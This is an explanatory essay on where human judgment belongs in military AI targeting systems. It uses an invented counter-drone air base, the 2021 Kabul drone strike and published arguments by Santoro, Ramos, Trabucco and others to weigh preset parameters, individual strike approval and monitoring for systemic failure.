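# Human judgment in military AI: setting parameters in advance, approving single strikes, and monitoring for systemic failure

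## Where people can intervene in a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort surveillance images, propose targets, guide drones and shoot down incoming weapons. Much of the public debate about these uses concerns whether a human still makes the decision to attack. Some writers on military affairs doubt that having a person approve every use of force beforehand is a sufficient safeguard, though it is a common reassurance. They focus instead on earlier decisions by the engineers who build a system and the commanders who configure it, and on operators who watch for signs that the whole system has gone wrong.

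Following one system from design to use is the easiest way to see where these people can intervene. The example here is an invented air base that has bought software to defend itself against small drones. The software uses data from radars, cameras and radio receivers to track nearby flying objects. It estimates what each object is and pairs the hostile ones with a weapon, either a gun or a jammer that cuts a drone's radio link. Real systems work in much the same way. US forces connect their counter-drone equipment through a network called Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on an AI upgrade that, according to its maker Northrop Grumman, can produce engagement plans in under a quarter of a second. Joint Base San Antonio announced that in 2026 an American task force chose Lattice as a common command-and-control platform for counter-drone defence.

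### Before activation

The engineers may start work years before any attack. They collect recordings of drones, birds, helicopters and light aircraft, and use them to train a classifier, a program that gives each tracked object a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If they choose recordings that include few geese, the classifier may later mistake a flock of geese for a group of drones.

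They also build in limits that nobody at the base can change. The gun will not fire at anything larger than a small car, and it stops if it loses contact with the operator's console. They lay out the operator's screen and decide where the stop button sits. Some of these choices follow from policy. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons in the United States, requires a weapon to break off or get more input from the operator if it cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. Testers then fly drones at the system and count its mistakes.

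The commander receives a working product with many settings still open. These settings, called parameters, are values or rules that someone fixes before use to limit or steer the system. At the invented base, they include the boundaries of the zone in which the gun may fire, the routes friendly drones take home, the buildings to protect first, and the confidence score above which the system classifies an object as hostile.

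Air defence units that use no AI also have settings of this kind. The Department of the Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for brigades and smaller units, describes three levels of weapons control status. Under "weapons free", a unit engages any drone that it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it engages only drones that it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" it fires only in self-defence or on orders from above. An unidentified drone is therefore a target under "free" but not under "tight", however good the sensors are.

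A real base commander would not choose all of this alone. Rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons, come from higher up. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an area air defence commander in a theatre of war holds the authority to identify and engage air threats and may delegate it as far down as the commander of a single base. That base commander may then act inside a "base defense zone", which reaches only as far as the base's own short-range weapons and has set procedures for entering and leaving. Commanders of bases on American soil may extend their defences beyond the fence line, according to the Department of War's fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the US Homeland* (February 2026).

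The system will make two kinds of mistakes, whatever values the commander picks. A false engagement is an attack on something that is not a lawful or intended target, such as a hobbyist's quadcopter or one of the base's own drones. A missed threat is a real threat that the system, or the person using it, fails to identify. Suppose the commander requires a confidence score of 0.9 on quiet days and 0.7 when an attack is imminent. At 0.7, the system will let fewer hostile drones through, but it will also shoot at more things it should have left alone. Calibration means choosing parameter values so that the system strikes the intended balance between these errors.

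Both errors are plausible. The Department of the Army warns that many friendly drones carry no equipment for identifying themselves and look the same as hostile ones. A unit that gives lower ranks the authority to fire can respond faster, but it risks shooting down its own aircraft. In January 2024, defenses at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan, missed a drone that killed three American soldiers. An early report, Schmitt's *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*, cited two officials who attributed the miss partly to confusion with an American drone returning at the same time. Army investigators later gave a different account, reported by Stars and Stripes (2025), in which the outpost had only electronic warfare equipment against drones and had unsuccessfully requested a radar better able to detect them. On that account, the miss resulted partly from equipment gaps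 that existed well before the drone took off.

### During an attack

One night the base's radar picks up twelve objects three kilometres away, approaching at 40 metres per second. They will arrive in 75 seconds. The operator's screen shows them on a map, each with a label, a score, a proposed weapon and a countdown. The operator's next step depends on which mode the commander has set for the system.

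In the most familiar mode, individual approval, a person accepts or rejects each proposed engagement before it happens. This is usually called "human in the loop", where the loop is the cycle of decisions from detecting an object to firing at it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition by the campaign organisation Human Rights Watch, which says such weapons "select targets and deliver force only with a human command". An operator who reviews the twelve objects one by one has about six seconds for each.

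Under supervision with a veto, known as having a human "on the loop", the system fires at each hostile object as it enters the zone unless the operator intervenes. The operator may cancel one engagement or halt them all.

In the remaining mode, nobody intervenes after activation. For example, the crew may have gone to the shelter while the system runs on its existing settings. Writers call the human "out of the loop" or "off the loop", although a commander still chose those settings and switched the system on.

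Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The match is inexact because a semi-autonomous weapon may engage either a single target or a specific group that an operator has selected, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. If the operator at the base approved all twelve objects as a single formation, one press of a button would authorize all twelve engagements.

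The mode of human control often depends more on orders than on engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, able to step in while the drone carries out the mission. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target, which, as Just Security points out, puts the operator of the same drone in the loop.

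It can also be hard to say where a loop begins and ends. The King's Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* describes a pilot who identifies a hostile aircraft by radar and releases a missile, which then flies to a predetermined area, switches on its own radar and finds the target. A human is in the loop if it begins with the pilot's decision to launch, but not if it begins with the missile's search.

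DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop the vocabulary, in part because it sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement. One of his examples, which resembles the invented base, is C-RAM, a gun system that protects bases against rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that some critics consider the person effectively out of the loop. An operator may also defer to the software because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. By contrast, The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* treats the requirement of a human in the loop as a very clear line for a ban. Patriot anti-missile batteries would be permitted because, although programmers define the targeting criteria, a person must still press "Confirm". The drawback is that the ban would cover many weapons already in use. Horowitz (2025)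 stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop.

Back at the base, the commander has chosen supervision with a veto. The operator deals with the twelve marks while a watch officer at the next console follows the system's decisions as a whole. She tracks how many objects it has labelled hostile in the past hour, which direction they came from, and how often the cameras confirmed the label. She notices that nearly all the doubtful cases come from over the lake and that the cameras show geese, a pattern she could not have seen in any single engagement. She switches that sector to individual approval and leaves the rest of the defence running.

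### After the attack

The software logs every track, score, shot and keystroke. The next morning, a review team finds from the log that the gun destroyed one of the base's own survey drones, which had strayed from its route home. The classifier had scored the drone as hostile at 0.74, so the gun would not have fired on a quiet day, when the threshold is 0.9.

The right correction isn't obvious. The commander could raise the threshold again and accept a greater risk of missing a real attack, or could widen the safe route. The engineers could add recordings of that drone model to the training data, but the testers would then have to repeat their trials, because fixing one mistake may introduce another. The team also looks for drift, a change in the environment or the system that means the system no longer performs as it did in testing. For example, the enemy may have bought a new type of drone,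 or the geese may have arrived for the winter.

Units already do some of this without AI. The Department of the Army tells brigade air defence staff to assess their defences after each engagement, adjust them, and share the lessons with the units above and below. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* proposes a more continuous process for autonomous systems, in which an archive of the system's decisions and its operators' inputs would support both legal review and recalibration.

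### Three places for judgment

People at the base thus exercised judgment in three ways. In design, engineers chose the training data and the fixed limits. In calibration, the commander set the threshold and the zone. In operational monitoring, the watch officer followed the system's behaviour over many decisions and had the power to restrict or stop it. She was watching for systemic failure, a fault that affects many of the system's decisions rather than just one. Individual approval differs from all three because it concerns one engagement at a time.

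Some authors treat design and calibration as a single stage. In the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, writes that judgment at the "system level" covers setting parameters, calibrating trade-offs and applying the constraints of doctrine and ethics. Operators then monitor the system's performance. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* similarly places human authority "upstream", in design and authorisation, for weapons that select targets within a defined mission.

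"System level" is a useful term for everything people decide before use, including engineers' design choices and commanders' settings. Grouping these decisions makes sense because both determine in advance how the system will treat objects nobody has seen yet. But different people make them at different times. Engineers train the classifier without knowing the flight plan for a particular night, and a commander who has that plan an hour before an attack can't retrain the classifier.

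Santoro refers to missed threats and false alarms, in that order, as Type I and Type II errors. Statisticians normally use the labels the other way round, with false alarms as Type I.

### Weapons and decision-support systems

The base's defence is an autonomous weapon system in two of its three modes. Such a weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Supervision with a veto also meets this definition, because the operator can intervene but the weapon engages without waiting for them. Under individual approval, the software serves as a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to decide on.

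Decision-support software need not be attached to a weapon. Suppose intelligence officers at the base want to find where the drones took off. A program searches satellite images and radio intercepts and ranks twenty buildings by how suspicious they look. An officer studies the list and picks one, and aircraft bomb it the next day. Public attention now centres on this kind of software. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that US forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the war with Iran through a military platform named the Maven Smart System. The paper argues that the spread of AI into a wider range of military operations is more urgent than autonomy itself.

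Both kinds of system raise the question of where human judgment enters, but for different reasons. When an autonomous weapon fires, no person has considered that particular shot, so any human judgment behind it came from the people who designed, calibrated or supervised the weapon. With the list of buildings, an officer does consider the strike, but sees only the twenty buildings that the program ranked highest. The engineers who chose what counts as suspicious and whoever set the length of the list have already shaped the officer's decision.

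The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons is also less firm than the definitions suggest. At the base, changing one setting turns decision support into an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software directing a group of drones can itself select and engage targets in the sense of the Pentagon's definition, so the term "autonomous weapons system" should cover that software as well as the munitions it commands. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI "agents" that draw up courses of action for a commander belong in the Pentagon's categories.

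### "Meaningful human control"

Campaigners, lawyers and diplomats, including delegates to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, often call for "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition. The US government prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which also has no agreed definition. US diplomats said in 2016 that this wording was deliberately flexible because the right level varies with the circumstances.

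One dispute is about when people must exercise control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise a Dutch approach that would allow a weapon to act without human restraint once people have deployed it, especially where civilians are present. They also criticise applying a single strict protocol to every weapon, since milder control might be enough for some defensive systems, such as those that stop incoming rockets. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting, and would let people establish it by various means and at different stages, including development. Others take the phrase to require an operator, but disagree over whether that operator must be in the loop or may be on it. Under only some of these readings did the invented base have meaningful human control on the night of the attack.

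## The argument for moving judgment away from the single approval

In *Designing Lethal Decisions*, which the Modern War Institute published on 16 April 2026, Santoro argues that a last-minute human check is least reliable where the stakes are highest. This challenges the common assumption that the more harm a mistake would do, the more important it is for a person to make the final decision. In traffic management or routine policing, a supervisor can often see an error, reverse the decision and accept the delay. In combat, people have little time and poor information, and nobody can undo a strike.

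### The white van

Santoro builds the argument around a hypothetical case in which intelligence reports have linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers or a drone crew then see one. The colour is almost no help, because most white vans are harmless, so they look at how the van moves, the time of day, how close it is to known threats and whether it behaves differently from the traffic around it. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle put them into a model, whereas many people would say that only a person on the spot can read such context.

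The rest of the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who approve single attacks do so late, under time pressure and stress.
2. They have no more information than the system has, and they can process less of it.
3. Every rule for deciding when to attack trades missed threats against false engagements, whether a person or a program applies it.
4. How much of each risk to accept is a matter of policy, which depends on doctrine, law and rules of engagement.
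5. Commanders and designers should therefore fix the balance beforehand, and operators should look for patterns of failure instead of overriding single decisions.

Santoro reports no data to support any of this, such as experimental results, error rates or records of a fielded system. The conclusion is also narrower than the essay's tone suggests. Santoro rejects approval only as the *primary* safeguard, and only when the operator is under extreme time pressure and has no information that the system lacks. The argument doesn't cover an operator who has time or who knows something extra.

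Brennan Deveraux of the US Army War College reaches a similar position from the commander's side. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. Taken literally, this is also true of landmines, which Deveraux counts as a precedent, so it can't be used to tell good control from bad. The practical proposals are more useful. Deveraux is wary of rules that apply everywhere, and wants trained and certified staff to plan each use with a checklist that requires restrictions specific to that mission. Much of the judgment would then come from a commander planning one operation, who knows far more about its conditions than the engineers did.

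### Is haste the problem?

A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 gives some idea of how far time pressure explains bad approvals. Three days earlier, a bombing at Kabul airport had killed 13 American service members. The strike cell, the team running the drone attack, was looking for a white Toyota Corolla. Over the previous 36 hours, the cell and American leaders at the airport had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, and the Corolla kept coming up. At 8:52 a.m., a white Corolla stopped at a compound they associated with ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. They followed it for eight hours and hit it with a missile at 4:53 p.m. This timeline comes from CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), a press briefing transcript. The strike killed three men and seven children, all civilians, according to JURIST's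 *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021).

McKenzie told reporters that this "was not a rushed strike", and a few minutes later spoke of "extreme time pressure". Both descriptions are fair, because eight hours is a long time to watch a car but too short to learn a driver's habits. The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, investigated and blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new facts as support for what one already believes. This bias led officials to see the driver's errands over those eight hours as sinister, CBS News reported, so watching for longer gave them more errands to misread.

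This supports Santoro's distrust of human approval, but not the explanation that haste is to blame. However, Said recommended a "red team" to argue against the cell's interpretation, which would add human judgment to the single strike instead of moving it elsewhere.

The last two minutes fit Santoro's argument less well. The car backed into a courtyard at 4:51. JURIST reported that the Americans failed to notice a child right before the strike, and that when they reviewed the footage afterwards they found a few partly hidden figures moving about. No commander could have known that morning who would be standing in the courtyard at 4:53, so a person or a device had to check at the end. Engineers might build a sensor that stops a strike when it detects a child, and it might do better than the strike cell did, but it would still be a late check on a single engagement. Santoro's argument is a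 reason not to rely on a *person* for that check, but the check is still needed.

### What the operator knows

The argument depends mainly on the premise that operators know no more than the system does. If that is true, a human check adds little, but operators often do know more.

At the invented air base, the gun destroyed a friendly survey drone that the classifier had scored as hostile at 0.74. An operator who had just taken a call from the survey team about a late drone would have had information that the software lacked. The engineers should probably add the survey team's flight schedule to the software, but phone calls and changes of plan will still come in after the last update.

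A person and a program may draw on different information even when they have identical sensor data. An operator who has seen geese all their life will recognise a flock on camera, even if the classifier labels it as drones. A second look can be useful even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the machine overall, as long as the two make different mistakes and the reviewer can tell which of them is right.

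A person who can wait may also learn something that nobody knows yet. Soldiers who see a white van can follow it, stop it at a checkpoint, or let it pass and warn the next post. An operator with twelve objects arriving in 75 seconds can do none of this. The premise therefore fits defence against incoming drones much better than it fits a strike that officers plan overnight from a list of buildings.

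*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a hearing in Washington where critics raised the concern in the title. Some of this time pressure is a choice, because a force that sets the pace of its own bombing can slow down. However, Petraeus and Flanagan, in *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn't ready for it*, predict that the side that waits for human approval will lose. They may be right, but their prediction has no bearing on whether people or machines identify targets more accurately.

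Designers also influence how much information an operator has and how long they have to use it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out that human-in-the-loop arrangements involve many technical design decisions and often fail for reasons outside the human's control. Some of the failures that Santoro attributes to late approval may instead result from a badly designed approval process.

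### Who should set the balance

Santoro's argument about the two kinds of error is stronger. Some trade-off between them always remains, but better sensors or longer observation can reduce both at once, so the threshold is not the only thing worth debating.

Santoro also argues persuasively that operators should not choose the balance themselves. Otherwise, two crews facing the same van would apply different standards depending on how frightened or tired they were. McKenzie made a similar point after the Kabul strike. The strike cell had worked to a standard of "reasonable certainty", and he said future strikes in Afghanistan would probably have to meet a higher one. He called that choice a policy matter, not a purely military one.

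The cell did have a standard, however, and its members went wrong in deciding whether this particular Corolla met it. A base commander who sets a threshold of 0.9 faces a similar difficulty, because the threshold is only useful if objects that score 0.9 are hostile about as often as the commander thinks. If the balance is a matter of policy, operators shouldn't set it, but that doesn't mean they shouldn't judge individual cases under it.

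Medicine separates the calibration of diagnostic tools from judgment about individual cases. Policing Insight describes how developers calibrate these tools according to the relative harm of different errors. They may accept more false alarms from a test for a contagious disease so that it misses fewer infected people. Medical professionals then look at the individual cases.

### Putting the cues into a model

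Santoro has told the van story more than once, with different degrees of confidence. In the military essay, Santoro writes that engineers can "in principle" incorporate the cues that guide a soldier. In a civilian version about counter-terrorism and emergency response, *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?*, Santoro writes that they "can and should". Neither version gives an example of anyone doing it.

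The Kabul strike shows why the step from "codifiable" to "codified" is a large one. The strike cell had the kind of cues Santoro describes, and Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* lists several. The car was the right make and colour, but Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan and often appear in threat reports. The driver took a laptop bag from his boss, which matched intelligence on how the airport bombers had worked. He also filled large containers with water for his home, and the cell took them for explosives. A program built on these cues would have flagged the same car.

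According to Said, the error came in linking the intelligence to one specific house and one specific car. "There's an art to that," he told reporters, as Janes recorded. To write a rule for making that link, engineers would need many past cases in which the right answer is known. They could easily film thousands of harmless Corollas, but they would have very few car bombs to compare them with. Even the right answers may be disputed. Just Security describes the compound where the surveillance began as misidentified, but McKenzie maintained after the inquiry that ISIS-K was using it and pointed out that rockets came from there the next day.

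Santoro's argument still has some merit here. Engineers who tried to codify the cues would have had to ask how many innocent drivers carry bags and load containers into white Corollas. Before anyone relied on the cues, the answer might have shown how little they proved.

### The novelty objection

A common objection to fixing decisions in advance is that battles differ too much for anyone to collect representative training data. Santoro replies that this "cuts both ways". If a model trained on extensive operational data can't make sense of a situation, one operator under stress is unlikely to do better. That reply is fair, but it doesn't support Santoro's further conclusion that predetermined rules matter most in unfamiliar situations, because a situation that neither the model nor the operator can make sense of gives no reason to prefer either.

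Preset rules also handle new situations poorly, because they rely on the model's outputs. The commander's threshold applies to scores from a classifier trained on old recordings. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments as a new risk of weapons that use AI for targeting. Decisions made in advance also become outdated. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* points out that a loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target, may strike hours or days after activation and miles from its launch point. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed legal limits on the duration and area of such attacks, partly for this reason.

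Santoro's fallback argument is that even in a novel situation, a system that encodes doctrine may apply the right priorities better than an individual does. This is plausible for priorities, since the risk to civilians that a commander may accept stays the same when the enemy buys a new type of drone. But the software may not identify the drone correctly, and no threshold makes up for a classifier that mislabels it with high confidence.

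Consistency, which Santoro values, makes this worse. If every unit runs the same software on the same settings, every unit repeats the same mistake, whereas operators deciding for themselves would make different ones. Santoro relies on monitoring to catch the repeated mistake. But the watch officer at the invented base needed a run of doubtful cases before she noticed the pattern over the lake. If each of those cases had been a white van, people might have died before she noticed.

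In an interview with Imminent, Santoro compares the final human veto to a passenger in a driverless car who refuses to let it swerve. He says overriding the car is foolish when the system is working correctly and has the right data. But the passenger doesn't know whether both conditions hold. Santoro wants people to monitor whether they do, and to distinguish a failing system from a sound one with bad data, because each calls for a different response. The monitor still needs a way to detect these problems before a crash.

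### Using both

A military can combine presets with approvals, as Santoro's own proposals for civilian government do. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) recommends that designers build in limits before deployment, including thresholds that trigger human review and restrictions on fully automated high-stakes decisions. The Institute for National Strategic Studies has proposed a military version in which designers encode the system's basic logic, commanders set mission parameters and ethical boundaries, and field supervisors can override the system's recommendations in real time.

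The air base could do this with two thresholds. For example, the software could fire on its own at objects that score above 0.9, ignore those below 0.7 and refer the rest to the operator. If two of the twelve objects fell in between, the operator would have up to 37 seconds for each instead of six. The survey drone, which scored 0.74, would have been one of the two, and a call to the survey team might have saved it.

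The weakness of this arrangement is that the software's score determines which cases the operator sees. If the software gave a flock of geese a score of 0.95, the operator would never see the case. A commander worried about high-scoring mistakes could require approval for certain types of target or certain areas, whatever the score, as the watch officer did for the sector over the lake. Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further by having Congress set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal engagements, which it argues is necessary for military effectiveness.

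### A case from ground combat

Nearly six months after Santoro's essay, the Modern War Institute published *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), which argues for keeping the decision to kill with a person. It begins with Ray Ramos's own mistake. In August 2009, his platoon of US Army Rangers was twenty hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. The Rangers had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Ramos's snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one by gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

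Ramos believes that AI which combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he objects to letting it make the decision. He concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, because these settings have little clutter. On a city street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. In his view, software compares such a scene with statistical patterns without ever understanding it, and more data will not change that.

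His own story loosely fits that conclusion. An experienced leader with elite troops and good communications misjudged a single engagement. He was tired and under fire, as Santoro would expect. Heller (2023), a legal scholar's challenge to the usual objections to autonomous weapons, contends that critics have in mind a soldier who perceives accurately and reasons well, but nobody on that ridge did so.

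But the incident doesn't show that preset rules would have worked better. A rule requiring two or even three sources to agree would have let the Rangers fire, because the intercepts, the snipers and the gunners all agreed. A rule against firing near friendly troops would have helped only if the system had their location, and in that case a warning to Ramos might have worked just as well. Ramos also wasn't reviewing a machine's recommendation that day, so his mistake isn't evidence of how well people review them.

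The incident most strongly supports giving people better information before they decide, which both writers could accept. Ramos says so himself. Santoro could see it as good design, but accepting it would mean giving up the premise that the operator has nothing to add.

Ramos's distinction between ground and sky is useful but too simple, because the sky above the hypothetical base contained geese and a stray survey drone. His claim that software can never judge also doesn't establish how often it would be wrong. A program that understands nothing could misidentify fewer people than a frightened platoon does, or many more.

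### What evidence would have to show

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts that neither writer supplies:

- How often do people who approve single recommendations catch the machine's errors, and how often do they overrule it when it is right? Santoro needs the first figure to be low or the second to be high, at least under time pressure.
- Do people do much better with more time or a separate source of information? If so, the fault lies in how armed forces arrange approvals.
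- Can someone watching many decisions spot a systemic failure early enough to prevent most of the harm? Santoro's alternative depends on this as much as on good parameters.
- Do settings that commanders choose in advance produce the intended balance of errors in the field, including in conditions that testers did not foresee?

Single incidents can't answer these questions. Santoro himself makes this point in the interview with Imminent, where he complains that people count the harms AI causes but not the opportunities for harm, which he calls the "denominator problem". The white van is not a case of a bad approval, and Kabul and Khowst are two bad approvals out of an unknown number.

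## Which functions belong to designers, commanders and operators

Santoro groups designers and commanders together at the "system level". Other writers usually separate them, and some add testers, intelligence staff or the company that supplies the software. They largely agree that much of the judgment comes before an attack, but they disagree about what the operator should still be able to do once the weapon is running. The main disagreement is whether the operator needs the power to stop a single engagement.

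### Three jobs

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, offers the simplest division. Her three articles on the subject in the journal *International Law Studies* cover software designers, commanders and operators in turn, and she summarises them in *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published by Just Security.

Designers and commanders make much the same choices as they do at the air base, from the training data to the area where the weapon may fire. In Trabucco's account, commanders also decide whether to use the weapon at all, train the unit, maintain the weapon and oversee updates. Operators "guide, observe, and terminate". They authorise adjustments that keep the weapon within the law and the commander's intent, watch its behaviour in real time, and end engagements that risk breaking the law or going beyond the mission.

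The list omits approving each attack because a weapon that must wait for a person to say yes loses the advantage of being autonomous, as Trabucco had explained in an earlier essay for the Modern War Institute. She now thinks operators have, in some ways, the least control of anyone involved, because they get tired, trust the machine too much and can't keep up with it.

But an operator who is too slow or too trusting to approve attacks well will probably also struggle to stop them. A veto takes less effort than approval because the operator has to act only on doubtful cases, but recognising a doubtful case takes much the same knowledge as approving a sound one.

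Trabucco thinks commanders don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of bullets, as long as experts explain the risks. The comparison is limited because a bullet obeys the same physics everywhere, while a classifier may work well over a desert and badly over a lake full of geese. Trabucco allows for this by asking that commanders be told how the system fails under specific conditions.

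### The people in between

Boardman and McNeish give a longer list of jobs in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. Both work at Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, and they draw on four years of work by a NATO research group. The group's account of a system's life cycle starts with law, policy and military culture, then covers design, testing, training, mission planning, the mission itself, and a debrief, after which the system may go back to the engineers. Testers have to check both whether the system works and whether people can really control it.

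Boardman and McNeish break control down into six conditions. A person needs:

- a real choice between courses of action
- some means of changing what the system does
- enough time to use it
- an understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the system's state
- the ability to predict what the system will do

The NATO group turned these into draft requirements for engineers and testers. One requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation and act, and each project has to replace the bracketed phrase with something measurable. This is a sensible way to make a vague idea testable, but most of the disagreement is about what that replacement should be. Six seconds per object at the air base might count as sufficient in one project and not in another.

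People can meet some of these conditions before the attack. Boardman and McNeish write that live supervision may not be feasible when the enemy jams the link, a response is needed too quickly, there are too many systems to watch, or the information is too complex to follow. "Prior control" may then be the only kind available, and somebody has to think through the legal and moral complications in advance.

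Boardman's work with another Dstl colleague, Fiona Butcher, sounds stricter. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes their call for systems that let people step in and that "require their input in specific steps of the targeting cycle". This requirement is compatible with prior control only if those steps can come before launch.

Boardman and McNeish also cite Umbrello, who writes on the ethics of autonomous weapons and considers control over design stricter than control during use. An operator may be able to stop a weapon without understanding why it behaves as it does. Umbrello proposes control at two levels. Planners control operations by restricting where the weapon goes and what it may attack. Engineers control design by making the weapon respond to what matters morally to the people responsible for it, and at least one person involved in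 its design or use must understand what it can do. If both levels of control are in place, Umbrello sees no problem with even a fully autonomous weapon, but is less sure about ground weapons, which meet changing situations at close range. The requirement for one knowledgeable person is weak, because that person could be an engineer who left the company years before the attack.

### A pilot who cannot see the target

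Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how armed forces choose targets, shows that operators of crewed aircraft may also contribute little judgment. Her guest post on a Red Cross (ICRC) blog, *Autonomous weapons*, describes an F-16 pilot's mission to bomb a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain.

Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim point, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians, the recommended weapons and a weather forecast. The mission then has six steps:

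1. **Find.** The pilot flies to the area from which the GPS-guided bombs can reach the compound.
2. **Fix.** Cloud hides the compound, so the pilot relies on the aircraft's systems and on the planners' earlier checks.
3. **Track.** There is almost nothing to do, because a compound doesn't move.
4. **Target.** Intelligence staff, lawyers and the commander have already vetted the target, so the pilot only has to load the coordinates.
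5. **Engage.** The computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite.
6. **Assess.** The pilot reports what little is visible, and others may have to find out what the bomb did.

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or does the legal analysis. The pilot is a human in the loop in the usual sense, but the planning staff made the judgment about the compound.

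That staff can be large. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. In a NATO campaign, the member states' council approves broad sets of targets, and the joint force commander turns political aims into military tasks. Staff then analyse, vet, validate, nominate and rank particular targets before anyone matches a weapon to them. Ekelhof suggests that intelligence personnel do about 85 to 90 percent of targeting. They are not a separate group among Trabucco's three, although they do the kind of work that went wrong in Kabul, linking intelligence to a particular house or car.

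Ekelhof's example shows that someone can press the button without judging the target. The planners had already made a decision about this particular compound, with better information than the pilot had, so the example doesn't show that general rules can replace judgment about single targets. The air base commander who sets a threshold of 0.9, by contrast, is deciding how to treat objects that nobody has seen yet.

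Planners also make mistakes, and a pilot in this position has little chance of noticing them. In May 1999, the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with the same type of GPS-guided bomb, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the coordinates, relying partly on faulty maps, and reviewers missed the error.

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, recounts the embassy bombing and concludes that people should certify weapons and targets instead of trying to control each attack as it happens. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate under specified conditions. The manufacturer and the armed force would separately have to prove that the weapon can identify and engage such a target better than people can.

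Cummings thought that the Tomahawk cruise missile already passed this test against fixed, well-mapped buildings, but that no weapon using machine learning to find moving targets came close. Her evidence on the second point, which includes software that misidentified overturned vehicles, dates from 2019 and is a weak guide to current systems. The test still makes sense, but it is demanding because testers would have to measure how often people make mistakes under the same conditions, including conditions that nobody has met yet. Certifying the weapon also wouldn't have prevented the embassy bombing, since the bomb hit the location the planners had chosen.

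### The "wider loop"

If planners have already judged the target, perhaps no one needs to judge it again. The Dutch government has taken this view, arguing for a "wider loop" in which commanders exercise human control when they plan the attack. (The Dutch defence and foreign ministries also commissioned Ekelhof's research.) The American position is similar. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, quotes the US argument that the key issue is ensuring "machines help effectuate the intention of commanders" and operators. The International Committee of the Red Cross has said that neither idea adequately captures the human control that the law of war requires.

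Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, accept that control at the planning stage can help somewhat when targets are fixed and known in advance. It helps far less with targets that appear during the mission. Loitering munitions are especially troubling because civilians may enter the area after launch, when the state still has a duty to protect them but nobody acting for it can influence what happens.

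Their alternative makes the operator's role depend on the weapon's mission, its surroundings and how it works. By default, a person would choose the target, perhaps from options that a program suggests. States could then agree on exceptions:

- For targets planned in advance, the program could select the target and a person would approve the attack. The same would apply in places such as the high seas or deserts, if a person has confirmed that there are no civilians.
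- For systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as Israel's Iron Dome, a veto could be enough.
- Weapons that loiter, operate in swarms or rely on learned decision-making would need stricter control.
- No exception would cover a weapon that selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

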